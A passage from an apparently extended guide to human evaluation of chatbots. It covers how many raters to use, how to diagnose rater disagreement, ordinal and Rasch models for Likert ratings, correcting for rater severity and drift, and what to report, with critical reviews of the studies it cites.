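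Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusion from data. They simulated pairs of studies and checked how often the second ranked systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They also strongly recommend having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input, and dividing the work equally among raters. They caution that the advice on single ratings may not hold outside translation, because the balance between rater noise and item differences could differ in other tasks.

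Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to contradict this. They ran simulations based on five sets of human labels, mostly about whether text was toxic, offensive or unsafe. About 1,000 ratings in total, or fewer, were enough to tell two models apart on at least one measure, but this nearly always took more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. Korn and Welty's summary for Google, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), says the usual three to five raters per item are often too few.

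These results differ because the studies set a different task, in which models predict the labels people would give and are scored against human ratings. If the aim is to predict how opinion divides, for instance that 60% of people find a comment offensive, a few raters can't establish the true division. When the aim was only to match the majority's answer, Korn and Welty report that adding items generally helped more than adding raters. Comparing two chatbots' average helpfulness is closer to the translation study, while testing an automated judge against the spread of human opinion requires many raters per item.

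Cost can also justify a few extra raters. A new conversation may take half an hour of a participant's time, while another reading of an old one takes a few minutes. If a conversation costs *c* times as much as a rating, the most efficient number of raters per conversation is

√(*c* × (1 − *r*) / *r*)

With a reliability of 0.24 and a conversation that costs five times as much as a rating, this comes to about four raters per conversation. If the two cost the same, it is a little under two.

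A team that collects one rating per conversation should still have a second person rate some of the conversations, perhaps 100 chosen at random. Without these second ratings, the team can't estimate *r* or tell whether its raters agree. It can't rely on another study's estimate, because reliability varies with the quality being rated and is especially low for traits such as rapport. Second ratings also show which conversations raters disagree about, though not whether the cause is a rater's mistake or a real difference of opinion.

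## Telling rater error from real difference of opinion

When second ratings show that raters disagree, the right response depends on the cause. A careless rater's answers should be excluded, and a vague question needs rewriting. If raters want different things from a chatbot, averaging their ratings hides that difference. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, traces disagreement to ambiguous material, badly designed tasks and the raters themselves, and separates random variation from variation that follows a pattern. Agreement statistics can't make that distinction, because either kind of variation can produce a kappa of 0.3.

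### Asking the same person twice

The simplest test is to show a rater the same replies again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people judged pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT questions. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten of the raters judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same reply preferred three days later |
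|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The sample is small. The gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors, and even that assumes the answers are independent, although they came from just ten people.

Still, a repeat rate shows how much agreement to expect between different people. As in the previous section, two raters who each favour the same reply 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs. By the same arithmetic, each repeats 68% of their own choices. So raters who agree with each other about as often as they agree with themselves may not differ in taste.

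Now suppose half the raters lean 80% towards A and the other half lean 80% towards B. Each person still repeats 68% of their choices, but two people picked at random agree only 50% of the time. The drop from 68% to 50% is evidence of a real difference of opinion. The memory study couldn't test for such a difference, because each person judged replies written for them and nobody else judged the same pairs.

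### Carelessness

Careless raters disagree with other raters and with themselves, but their work usually shows other signs of carelessness too. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They then removed 19 raters (15%) for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Experts had rated over 40% of the conversations as harmless and about a fifth as extremely harmful, so giving them all the same label was very unlikely to reflect a real opinion.

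Other studies remove far fewer people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the US and UK each chatted with two unnamed chatbots at once and compared them. An AI model watched for one-word messages and other signs of low effort. Participants who got three warnings had to leave, and they made up less than 1.6% of the sample. The length of the work probably explains part of the difference. A HUMAINE session took about 15 minutes, while judging 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria takes long enough that raters can lose patience.

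### Opinions made up on the spot

An attentive rater can also give an answer without having an opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same policy questions at different times often gave barely related answers. Many of them apparently had no view and answered to be cooperative.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements. RLHF relies on the assumptions that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when raters differ. Other researchers had already challenged the last assumption by arguing that disagreement can be legitimate. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, arguing that researchers should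 check that the answers are preferences before debating how to combine them.

Their evidence comes mainly from two existing data sets, the first of which is PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 chatbots. Participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100 without showing the number. Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types:

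| Type | What lies behind the answer | Scores one person gave the same reply | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly answer to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view assembled from whatever stood out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
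| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 91 and 50 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | Use it, and keep differences between people visible |

The researchers test for these types by looking for answers that change when they shouldn't, such as after a delay, a rewording or a swap in the order of the replies. They also check whether a rater answers related items consistently.

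An analysis of PRISM found 683 pairs of closely matching items that the same person had scored. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 44 that had the same message, reply and chatbot, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

Those numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Only 65 of the original 136 cases had identical replies, so some of the others may reflect a real difference between the two replies rather than inconsistency.

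Several of the 44 cases probably don't involve a delay either. In one, a user thanked the chatbot for its advice and scored the same answer, about "better investing your money", at 100 and 50. The same person is very unlikely to have had that exact exchange twice. After the opening turn, though, PRISM showed two replies from the same chatbot together, and two short replies could easily have been identical. A user who sees two identical replies may score one higher just to pick a winner.

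For the second data set, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests instead. They considered three of these pairs equivalent, and a person's two ratings for an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of that request.

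However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The two reactor requests had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so many raters may have seen a difference in meaning that the researcher didn't. In another pair, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

### The raters behind the 18.6%

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. The filter compares how much a person's scores vary among different requests on one theme with how much they vary within random sets of that person's scores. It doesn't use repeated or reworded items.

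Suppose a theme includes "How do locksmiths open a jammed lock?" and "How do I open my neighbour's lock without leaving marks?" Other things being equal, a rater who scores these 5 and 90 counts as less consistent than one who scores them 70 and 75, although the first seems to be reading more carefully. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests at many levels of harm, so a good rater's scores should vary.

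The 18.6% also seems to be the sum of two results. In simulations with five raters per request, using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The total is 28 out of 150, or 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts.

Any random half of the raters would also reverse some verdicts, especially here, because most of the requests were meant to be borderline. The paper doesn't report how many. It does show that the choice of filter matters, since the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. A chatbot trained only on their ratings would probably refuse more.

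### A weak preference or none

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which can be worth using. Such a person is often inconsistent, repeating a choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone guessing.

In the memory study, the 58.6% repeat rate for slight preferences is about what we would expect if raters leaned 70–30 towards one reply. That seems a fair definition of "slightly better", but with only 29 pairs, raters may also have been guessing. The researchers excluded slight preferences when they tested their automatic scorer, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the cases in which users hardly mind which reply they get.

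Repeating items can rarely show whether an individual rater is guessing or has a weak but real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and giving each rater 15 to 20 repeats. On 20 repeated comparisons, a rater who guesses will match their first choices about 10 times, give or take two. A rater who consistently has a 75% chance of choosing the response they prefer will match 12 or 13 times. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 125 repeats.

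If 5% of items are repeats, a rater has to judge 300 items to provide even 15 repeat judgments, and most people in a conversation study judge far fewer. A few repeats from each of many people can still show whether the group has stable preferences on a question, but not which members do.

Another clue is whether a rater's choices change with the order of the replies. If the rater picks whichever reply appears first, reply A should win about 50% of the time when averaged over both orders, whereas a weak preference for A should keep that average above 50%.

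Raters also report having no preference if the form lets them. In HUMAINE, 65% of answers about trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of answers about the overall winner. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, which probably gave raters little reason to think either chatbot was safer.

### Vague criteria

Asking raters the same question again doesn't reveal that they understand it differently from one another. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "comforting", the first will choose reply A for the sleepless job-seeker every time and the second will choose B.

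In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of researchers separately tried to remove this vagueness, each writing their own guidelines for scoring chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Two of the pairs scored the same 50 replies repeatedly, discussing their differences each time, until their average kappa across the three qualities reached 0.7. They then did the same with new replies.

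Partners came to agree with each other more than with the other pair. The paper compares this to common law, in which each country's courts build their own precedents. For information content, one pair judged how specific a reply was, while the other judged its length and factual accuracy. For humanlikeness, some of the remaining pairs ignored the user's message, so a reply that merely repeated it could score well, while others marked such a reply down.

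The guidelines also worked less well for other people. Lee and colleagues recruited crowdworkers who had agreed with the researchers in a trial, with an average kappa above 0.7, and gave them 400 replies to rate. Workers using the first pair's guidelines had a kappa of 0.09 with each other on information content. Across the four pairs that had skipped the repeated scoring, the average kappa on humanlikeness was 0.37 between workers who shared guidelines and 0.22 between workers who had different ones. The gap was smaller for appropriateness (0.42 and 0.38), probably because every pair had taken it to mean that the reply made sense in context.

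A team can raise agreement by adding rules to its guidelines until its raters are measuring something that no other team would call humanlikeness. A good test for this is to have a second team write its own guidelines independently and then compare the scores. Asking a few raters to explain their choices is cheaper.

Sometimes the user's request is the vague part. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in two collections of chatbot replies. MultiPref has four raters compare each pair of replies, and HelpSteer2 has three to five raters score each reply from 1 to 5. Leaving out cases with only ties and slight preferences, raters favoured different replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more of ten causes to each:

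| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
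| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences, not rater error. The causes in the table are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the replies without asking the raters. Most pairs of replies differ in length, including pairs that all raters agree on, so when raters disagree about a pair, a difference in length doesn't prove that length was the reason.

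Chance could also account for much of the disagreement. By a rough calculation that ignores ties, four raters with identical tastes who each pick the favoured reply 88% of the time will fail to be unanimous on 40% of pairs, close to the MultiPref figure. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who strongly preferred it, which is better evidence of real division.

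More context might settle some of these cases. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed over a 356-word reply and a 53-word one. They might have agreed if they had been told the user was in a shop. Context would help less with disagreements about refusals, since people who know exactly what the user wants can still disagree about whether a chatbot should provide it.

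### Different values

When raters understand a question the same way and answer it consistently but still disagree, the next step is to check whether their answers differ by group, such as by age or politics. HUMAINE recruited 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics to compare 28 chatbots. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

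Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable and a trivial change in preferences could move one several places. But this affects the comparisons by age, politics and ethnicity alike, so age probably does matter more than the other two. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that samples should be representative.

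PRISM covers more of the world, with participants born in 75 countries. One chatbot ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from 100 people were noisy. Some may also come from the topics, which participants chose themselves, because some chatbots did much better on controversial subjects than in ordinary conversation.

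Even the chatbot that Americans in PRISM chose most often had only a 45% chance of getting the top score when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single chatbot will satisfy everyone. They are probably right, although raters with identical tastes would also give their top scores to different chatbots if they rated inconsistently. Kirk and colleagues also found that choosing a chatbot using only men's ratings tended to leave everyone else with one they liked less.

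For its set of 350 conversations, DICES aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. It also has a larger set of 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in the US and India. In the smaller set, Latino raters agreed with each other most by a chance-corrected measure, while White raters agreed most by the share choosing the most popular answer. Both measures show how far members of a group agree with each other, not whether their opinions differ from another group's. The ethnic groups were also small, with 13 to 25 people each after careless raters were removed.

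PluriHarms suggests a limit to how much any such grouping can explain. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. These shares are low partly because the requests varied so much in harmfulness. Even so, someone's age, education and politics are weak predictors of how they will rate a particular request.

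### What to do about each cause

Checking for these causes in the order below makes sense because careless answers make every other pattern harder to see, and disagreement caused by a vague question can look like a clash of values.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Implausible speed, the same answer throughout, wrong choices on obvious pairs | Exclude the rater, under a rule written before the data came in |
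| No real opinion | Repeat choices near 50% across many raters, or mostly ties | Exclude the item, or ask only whether the reply is acceptable |
| Vague criterion | Consistent raters who explain the question differently | Rewrite the question or add context, then collect new ratings |
| Different values | Consistent raters who share an understanding of the question but still divide | Report results by group |

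To check whether a difference between groups is real, a team can randomly shuffle the group labels many times and see how often a gap at least as large appears. It should choose the groups in advance, because with 22 groups some gap will look large by chance. It can also group raters by traits other than demographics. For the job-seeker's message, whether raters usually want advice or company might explain more than their age.

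Reporting results by group takes more raters. If the company comparing versions A and B splits its 200 raters into two equal groups, each group's win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the gap between the groups has a margin of about 14 points. But without the split, opposite preferences could cancel out to an overall win rate of 50%, and the company would conclude that the choice of version makes no difference.

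## Turning Likert ratings into scores

Most teams turn 1-to-5 ratings into a score for each chatbot by averaging them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-written text, cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers treated ratings as evenly spaced numbers.

### What an average assumes

Comparing averages makes sense if the steps between points are equal, if all raters use the scale in the same way, and if people prefer the chatbot with the higher average. Each row here breaks one of those assumptions:

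| Assumption | Ratings of version A | Ratings of version B | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 5 | A 3.00, B 2.75 |
| Same use of the scale | 5, 3, 3 | 1, 4, 4 | A 3.67, B 3.00 |
| People prefer the higher average | 4 ten times | 5 nine times, 1 once | A 4.0, B 4.6 |

In the first row, one rater scores four replies from each version. Suppose this rater gives a 5 only to exceptional replies, so that a 5 is equivalent to an 8 on a scale with equal steps. B's average then becomes (2 + 2 + 2 + 8) / 4 = 3.5, which is higher than A's.

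In the second row, three raters each score both versions. The first rater uses the whole scale, while the other two stay near the middle, a habit known as centrality. Two of the three prefer B by one point each, but the first rater's four-point preference for A outweighs theirs. That would be fair if the first rater's preference were four times as strong, but perhaps they just use more extreme numbers.

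The single 1 in the third row is for a reply with an invented drug dose. Many people would rather use A, even though its average is lower. One could defend averaging by arguing that such a reply deserves far less than a 1, but 1 is the lowest rating on the scale.

### How averaging can reverse a preference

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use utility theory to analyse the averaging of ratings. In this branch of economics, utility is a number for how good an outcome is to someone. They treat a chatbot as a lottery, since nobody knows in advance which reply it will give. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose choices obey four axioms always prefer the lottery with the higher average utility. So average ratings match a rater's preferences only if the rater obeys those axioms and the ratings measure utility.

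One axiom, independence, requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to both lotteries leaves the preference between them unchanged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give offensive text as a counterexample. If two chatbots both began to produce it, a company that had preferred one might be unable to use either, and would then no longer have a preference.

Even when a rater obeys all four axioms and sees the steps as equal, rounding can reverse the result. Suppose the rater has an exact sense of each reply's quality from 0 to 5 and rounds it up to a whole number:

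| | A: quality | A: rating | B: quality | B: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Reply 2 | 3.7 | 4 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Reply 3 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.20 | 4.00 |

Before rounding, system A's average is 0.30 higher than system B's. Rounding up adds 0.17 to A's average and 0.80 to B's, so B gains 0.63 more than A and finishes 0.33 ahead. The order reverses whenever rounding raises the worse system's average, relative to the better one's, by more than the true gap. Rounding up adds less than a point, so this can happen only when the systems are less than a point apart. In practice, most new versions are that close to the ones they replace.

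The example works because A's replies fall just below the cut-offs and B's just above them. Over hundreds of varied replies, rounding would usually add about half a point to both averages, so it's unlikely to cause a large reversal by itself.

Differences between raters are harder to dismiss. Averaging utilities across people works if they all agree on the best and worst possible replies and give those the same two numbers. Translators can come close to this if they first see a correct and an incorrect translation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think it can't be done for open conversation, where good replies vary so much.

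An alternative is *system-level probabilistic assessment*. Each rater reads several outputs from each of two systems and estimates the percentage chance that the first system writes better than the second. Raters decide how much weight to give a single terrible output. The researcher then averages the estimates and tests whether the mean differs from 50%.

The researchers tested this with stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest). Ninety raters each read stories written to five prompts. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 10% level after correction for multiple tests.

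| First against second | Expected winner | Average stated chance that the first is better | First's lead in 1-to-5 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada against people | People | 42%* | −0.82* |
| Babbage against Ada | Babbage | 69%* | 0.64* |
| Curie against Babbage | Curie | 63%* | 0.32 |
| Davinci against Curie | Davinci | 58%* | 0.24 |
| People against Davinci | Neither | 54% | −0.39* |

The paper counts all five results as correct for the new method and two for ratings. That is too harsh on the ratings, which put the four models in the expected order, though the gaps for two of the pairs were not significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate that every test had almost complete power even at the 0.1% level. This doesn't fit the two pairs without significant gaps. If the true gap equalled the observed one, a difference that fails at the 10% level would have less than a one-in-four chance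 of reaching the 0.1% level in a repeat study.

The expected tie in the last row is also doubtful. It rests on earlier evidence that readers couldn't tell Davinci's writing from a person's, but they might still have preferred one to the other, just as the students in the forum study preferred many answers they had correctly identified as AI-written.

Asking about whole systems is still useful when rare but severe failures matter. However, the answers don't show how much better one system is, and some raters have a poor grasp of probability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking the question in both directions and excluding anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

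### A hidden quality cut by thresholds

An ordinal model uses only the order of the ratings. It assumes that a rater's impression of a reply varies along a continuous hidden scale, and that thresholds cut this scale into the available ratings. An impression between the third and fourth thresholds, for example, becomes a 4. If impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then

P(rating = *k*) = Φ(τₖ − *q*) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − *q*)

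Here *q* is the reply's average quality, τₖ is the threshold between ratings *k* and *k* + 1, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of *x*. For a rating of 1, the second term is 0, and for a rating of 5, the first term is 1.

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, show how to get thresholds from ratings. Suppose 10% of raters give reply B to the sleepless job-seeker a 1, and 15% give it a 2. The first two thresholds are then −1.28 and −0.67, because a tenth of the bell curve lies below −1.28 and a quarter lies below −0.67. With the other ratings shown below, the remaining thresholds are 0 and 0.84. If reply A is half a unit better, its chance of a 5 is 1 − Φ(0.84 − 0.5), or about 37%.

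| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply B | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 3.35 |
| Reply A | 3.7% | 8.3% | 18.8% | 32.5% | 36.6% | 3.90 |

In practice, software estimates the thresholds and the gap together from the ratings. The hidden scale has the same unit as Thurstone's, so this half-unit gap is the same as the one his method gave when 64 of 100 raters chose A.

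Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, found that every article analysing Likert data in the three psychology journals they checked had treated the ratings as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce differences that don't exist, hide real ones or reverse their direction. The invented chatbots below illustrate all three errors. Thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 divide each chatbot's hidden quality into the five ratings, and the spread is the standard deviation of that quality.

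| Chatbot | Average hidden quality | Spread | Average rating | Error when compared with the steady chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 | |
| Erratic 1 | 4.00 | 2.0 | 3.67 | False alarm: equal quality, different ratings |
| Erratic 2 | 4.56 | 2.0 | 4.00 | Miss: different quality, equal ratings |
| Erratic 3 | 4.40 | 2.0 | 3.91 | Reversal: better quality, lower rating |

The scale's upper limit causes these errors. A reply with a hidden quality of 7 gets the same 5 as one with a quality of 4.6, so an erratic chatbot's best replies score too low, but most of its poor ones don't. Averaging several such ratings doesn't help, because they all have the same limit.

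Whether Erratic 3 is better than the steady chatbot depends on how far the bell curve holds above the top of the scale, which ratings can't confirm. Even if it is better, a team might reasonably prefer the steady chatbot, because about 7% of Erratic 3's replies would get a 1.

Treating ratings as evenly spaced can also make differences between systems harder to detect. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of computer-written text, then used the results to simulate studies comparing two systems, with 50 to 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The ordinal analysis was always more likely to detect the difference, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the evenly spaced analysis did with 100.

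The saving is probably smaller in real studies, because the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model that matched the ordinal analysis's assumptions exactly. The simulations also included only cases with a true difference, so they leave open whether this analysis raises more false alarms.

### When averages are good enough

If two chatbots have the same thresholds and the same spread, the one with higher hidden quality also gets the higher expected average rating. Researchers can check whether a ranking depends on how the points are numbered, without fitting a model, by comparing the share of ratings at or above each point. Reply A has a larger share than reply B at every point: 37% against 20% for 5s, 69% against 50% for 4 or above, 88% against 75% for 3 or above, and 96% against 90% for 2 or above. When one reply leads at every point like this, its average stays higher under any renumbering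 that keeps the points in order. The numbering can change which average is higher only if each reply leads at some point, as when one gets ten 4s and the other gets a mixture of 5s and a 1.

Averages are also easier to interpret. A product manager knows roughly what "0.2 points higher out of 5" means, but probably not "0.2 standard deviations on a latent scale". *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) makes a similar case for ordinary regression, but says ordinal models are often preferable when the scale has only a few points. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) defends the usual practice more broadly.

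Reanalysing real data with an ordinal model sometimes makes little difference. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed two sets of ratings from a virtual-reality study of four ways of learning a task. The original analysis had found no significant differences in how useful people thought the training was or in the workload they reported. The ordinal model also found none for usefulness. For workload, it found one significant difference in physical demand and one in stress. But it compared three conditions with a fourth on each of nine workload items, and one or two of those 27 tests should reach the 5% level by chance. The two analyses also tested slightly different things, because the original tested all four conditions together.

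Rank tests are a third option, but some also assume equal steps. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences. Syiem and Velloso counted 61 uses of it on ordinal data in 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction.

A sensible routine is to fit the ordinal model and calculate the averages. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, argue that anyone who has fitted an ordinal model to check the averages may as well use its results. Using the model's results makes sense for the statistical test, but readers will still want the averages.

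### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Suppose two raters score ten replies from each version of a chatbot, but divide the work unevenly:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 8 ratings, average 3.0 | 2 ratings, average 2.5 |
| Lenient rater | 2 ratings, average 4.5 | 8 ratings, average 4.0 |
| Raw average | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Both raters score version A half a point higher than version B, but B has the higher raw average because most of its ratings came from the lenient rater. The lenient rater scores each version 1.5 points higher than the strict rater does. Adding 0.75 to every strict rating and subtracting 0.75 from every lenient one removes this difference, giving A an average of 3.75 and B an average of 3.25.

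A mixed model makes this correction for many raters at once. In the notation of R, a free statistics program, it is

rating ~ version + (version | rater) + (version | message)

The first term is the difference between versions, which is what the team wants to know. The second lets raters differ in how strict they are and how much they prefer one version. The third lets user messages differ in how hard they are to answer well and how much better one version answers them. The model treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, so when a rater has given few ratings, it pulls the estimate of that rater's severity towards the average. Two raters are too few for this, but the arithmetic is similar. An ordinal mixed model has the same terms and adds thresholds between rating categories.

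Many teams instead subtract each rater's average, and often divide by that rater's standard deviation. In the example, the strict rater's average is 2.9 and the lenient rater's is 4.1. Subtracting these puts A ahead, but by only 0.32 instead of 0.5. The strict rater mostly saw the better version, so this method treats some of A's quality as the rater's generosity.

No method can separate severity from quality if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, stress that raters need overlapping work, and that several ratings of each reply aren't enough if separate groups of raters have no replies in common.

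They use a many-facet Rasch model, which comes from exam marking:

log(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold for *k*

The left side of the equation is the log of the odds that a reply gets a rating of *k* rather than *k* − 1. An item is difficult if high ratings on it are rare. The researchers gave each rater separate thresholds, so they could also detect centrality, which is a rater's tendency to overuse the middle of the scale.

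Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries. T5, which has 11 billion parameters, had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After correction, two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. The researchers conclude that lenient raters had made some systems look better than they were.

That explanation is hard to accept, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which should cancel most differences in severity. The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately, after they could not estimate a version covering all of them. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so their scores may not be comparable. The study does show how to find unusual raters, such as one of the 15 who stood out as strict and stayed unusually close to the middle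 of the scale. A supervisor could follow up with that rater.

### Combining several items

A team that asks four questions about helpfulness usually wants one score from them. The simplest method, Likert's own, is to add or average the answers. A common check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items correlate. It is different from Krippendorff's alpha. When the items have similar spreads, Cronbach's alpha is roughly the Spearman–Brown formula with items in place of raters. Four items with an average correlation of 0.59 give an alpha of 4 × 0.59 / (1 + 3 × 0.59) = 0.85.

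That is also the average alpha for the four ratings of each news summary (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality). It is high partly because overall quality includes the other three. Alpha would also be high if raters formed one general impression and repeated it four times.

Combining item ratings into one score causes problems when raters skip some items. Suppose "The reply dealt with what I asked" averages 4.5 and "I could act on this reply" averages 3. A chatbot whose raters often tick "can't judge" on the second item will get a higher average even if its replies are no better. A many-facet model corrects for this by estimating each item's difficulty, as long as skipping doesn't depend on quality.

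Such a model also shows whether the points on each item work as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied a ten-item questionnaire on hateful comments. Its designers had given the genocide item five answers, then reduced them to two because human raters hadn't used the five in a consistent order. When nine AI models answered the questionnaire, they agreed well on the violence item (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), even though its thresholds were out of order too. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a 4 means more than a 3.

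Researchers disagree about whether summed Likert items can be treated as ordinary numbers. Syiem and Velloso find much wider agreement that single items can't be. A team can avoid taking a side by fitting an ordinal model to all the items together and then converting the result back into points on the summed scale. Kurz (2022) explains how to do this in R in *Sum-score effect sizes for multilevel Bayesian cumulative probit models*.

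### Drift between days

A rater's severity can change over time, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends monitoring it. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* also allows a rating to depend on what the rater has just seen. Rating the versions in random order keeps this drift from favouring one of them. In chatbot studies, the group of raters may also change, as it probably did in the BlenderBot study.

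If a team can't rate all versions over the same days, it can have raters score a fixed set of old conversations each time. Suppose the old version averaged 3.8 in March and the new one averages 3.7 in June, while the fixed set fell from 3.6 to 3.3. Adding back the 0.3 gives the new version 4.0, which puts it 0.2 ahead.

This adjustment has its own margin of error. With 50 ratings of the fixed set in each month and a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the drift could be as large as 0.2, the same size as the new version's lead. The adjustment also assumes that raters became stricter by the same amount with every kind of conversation.

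### What to report

Many papers leave out basic information about their ratings. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human evaluations from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 34% of experiments omitted the number of ratings per item and 28% omitted the number of raters. Without these numbers, readers can't judge how precise an average is or how much it depends on a few people.

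A report should give the percentage of ratings at each point on the scale for each chatbot, because an average can hide a split between raters. It should also give the difference in scores between chatbots with a confidence interval, the number of raters and conversations, how many ratings each rater gave, and the dates of the ratings. If scores were corrected for rater severity or drift, the report should state the correction and include the uncorrected averages.

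The main sentence reporting the two-version study planned earlier might read: "Version B averaged 3.9 and version A 3.7, a difference of 0.2 points (95% interval 0.06 to 0.34), from 200 raters who each rated one conversation with each version." The interval assumes that the difference between a rater's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point.

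## Turning comparisons into rankings

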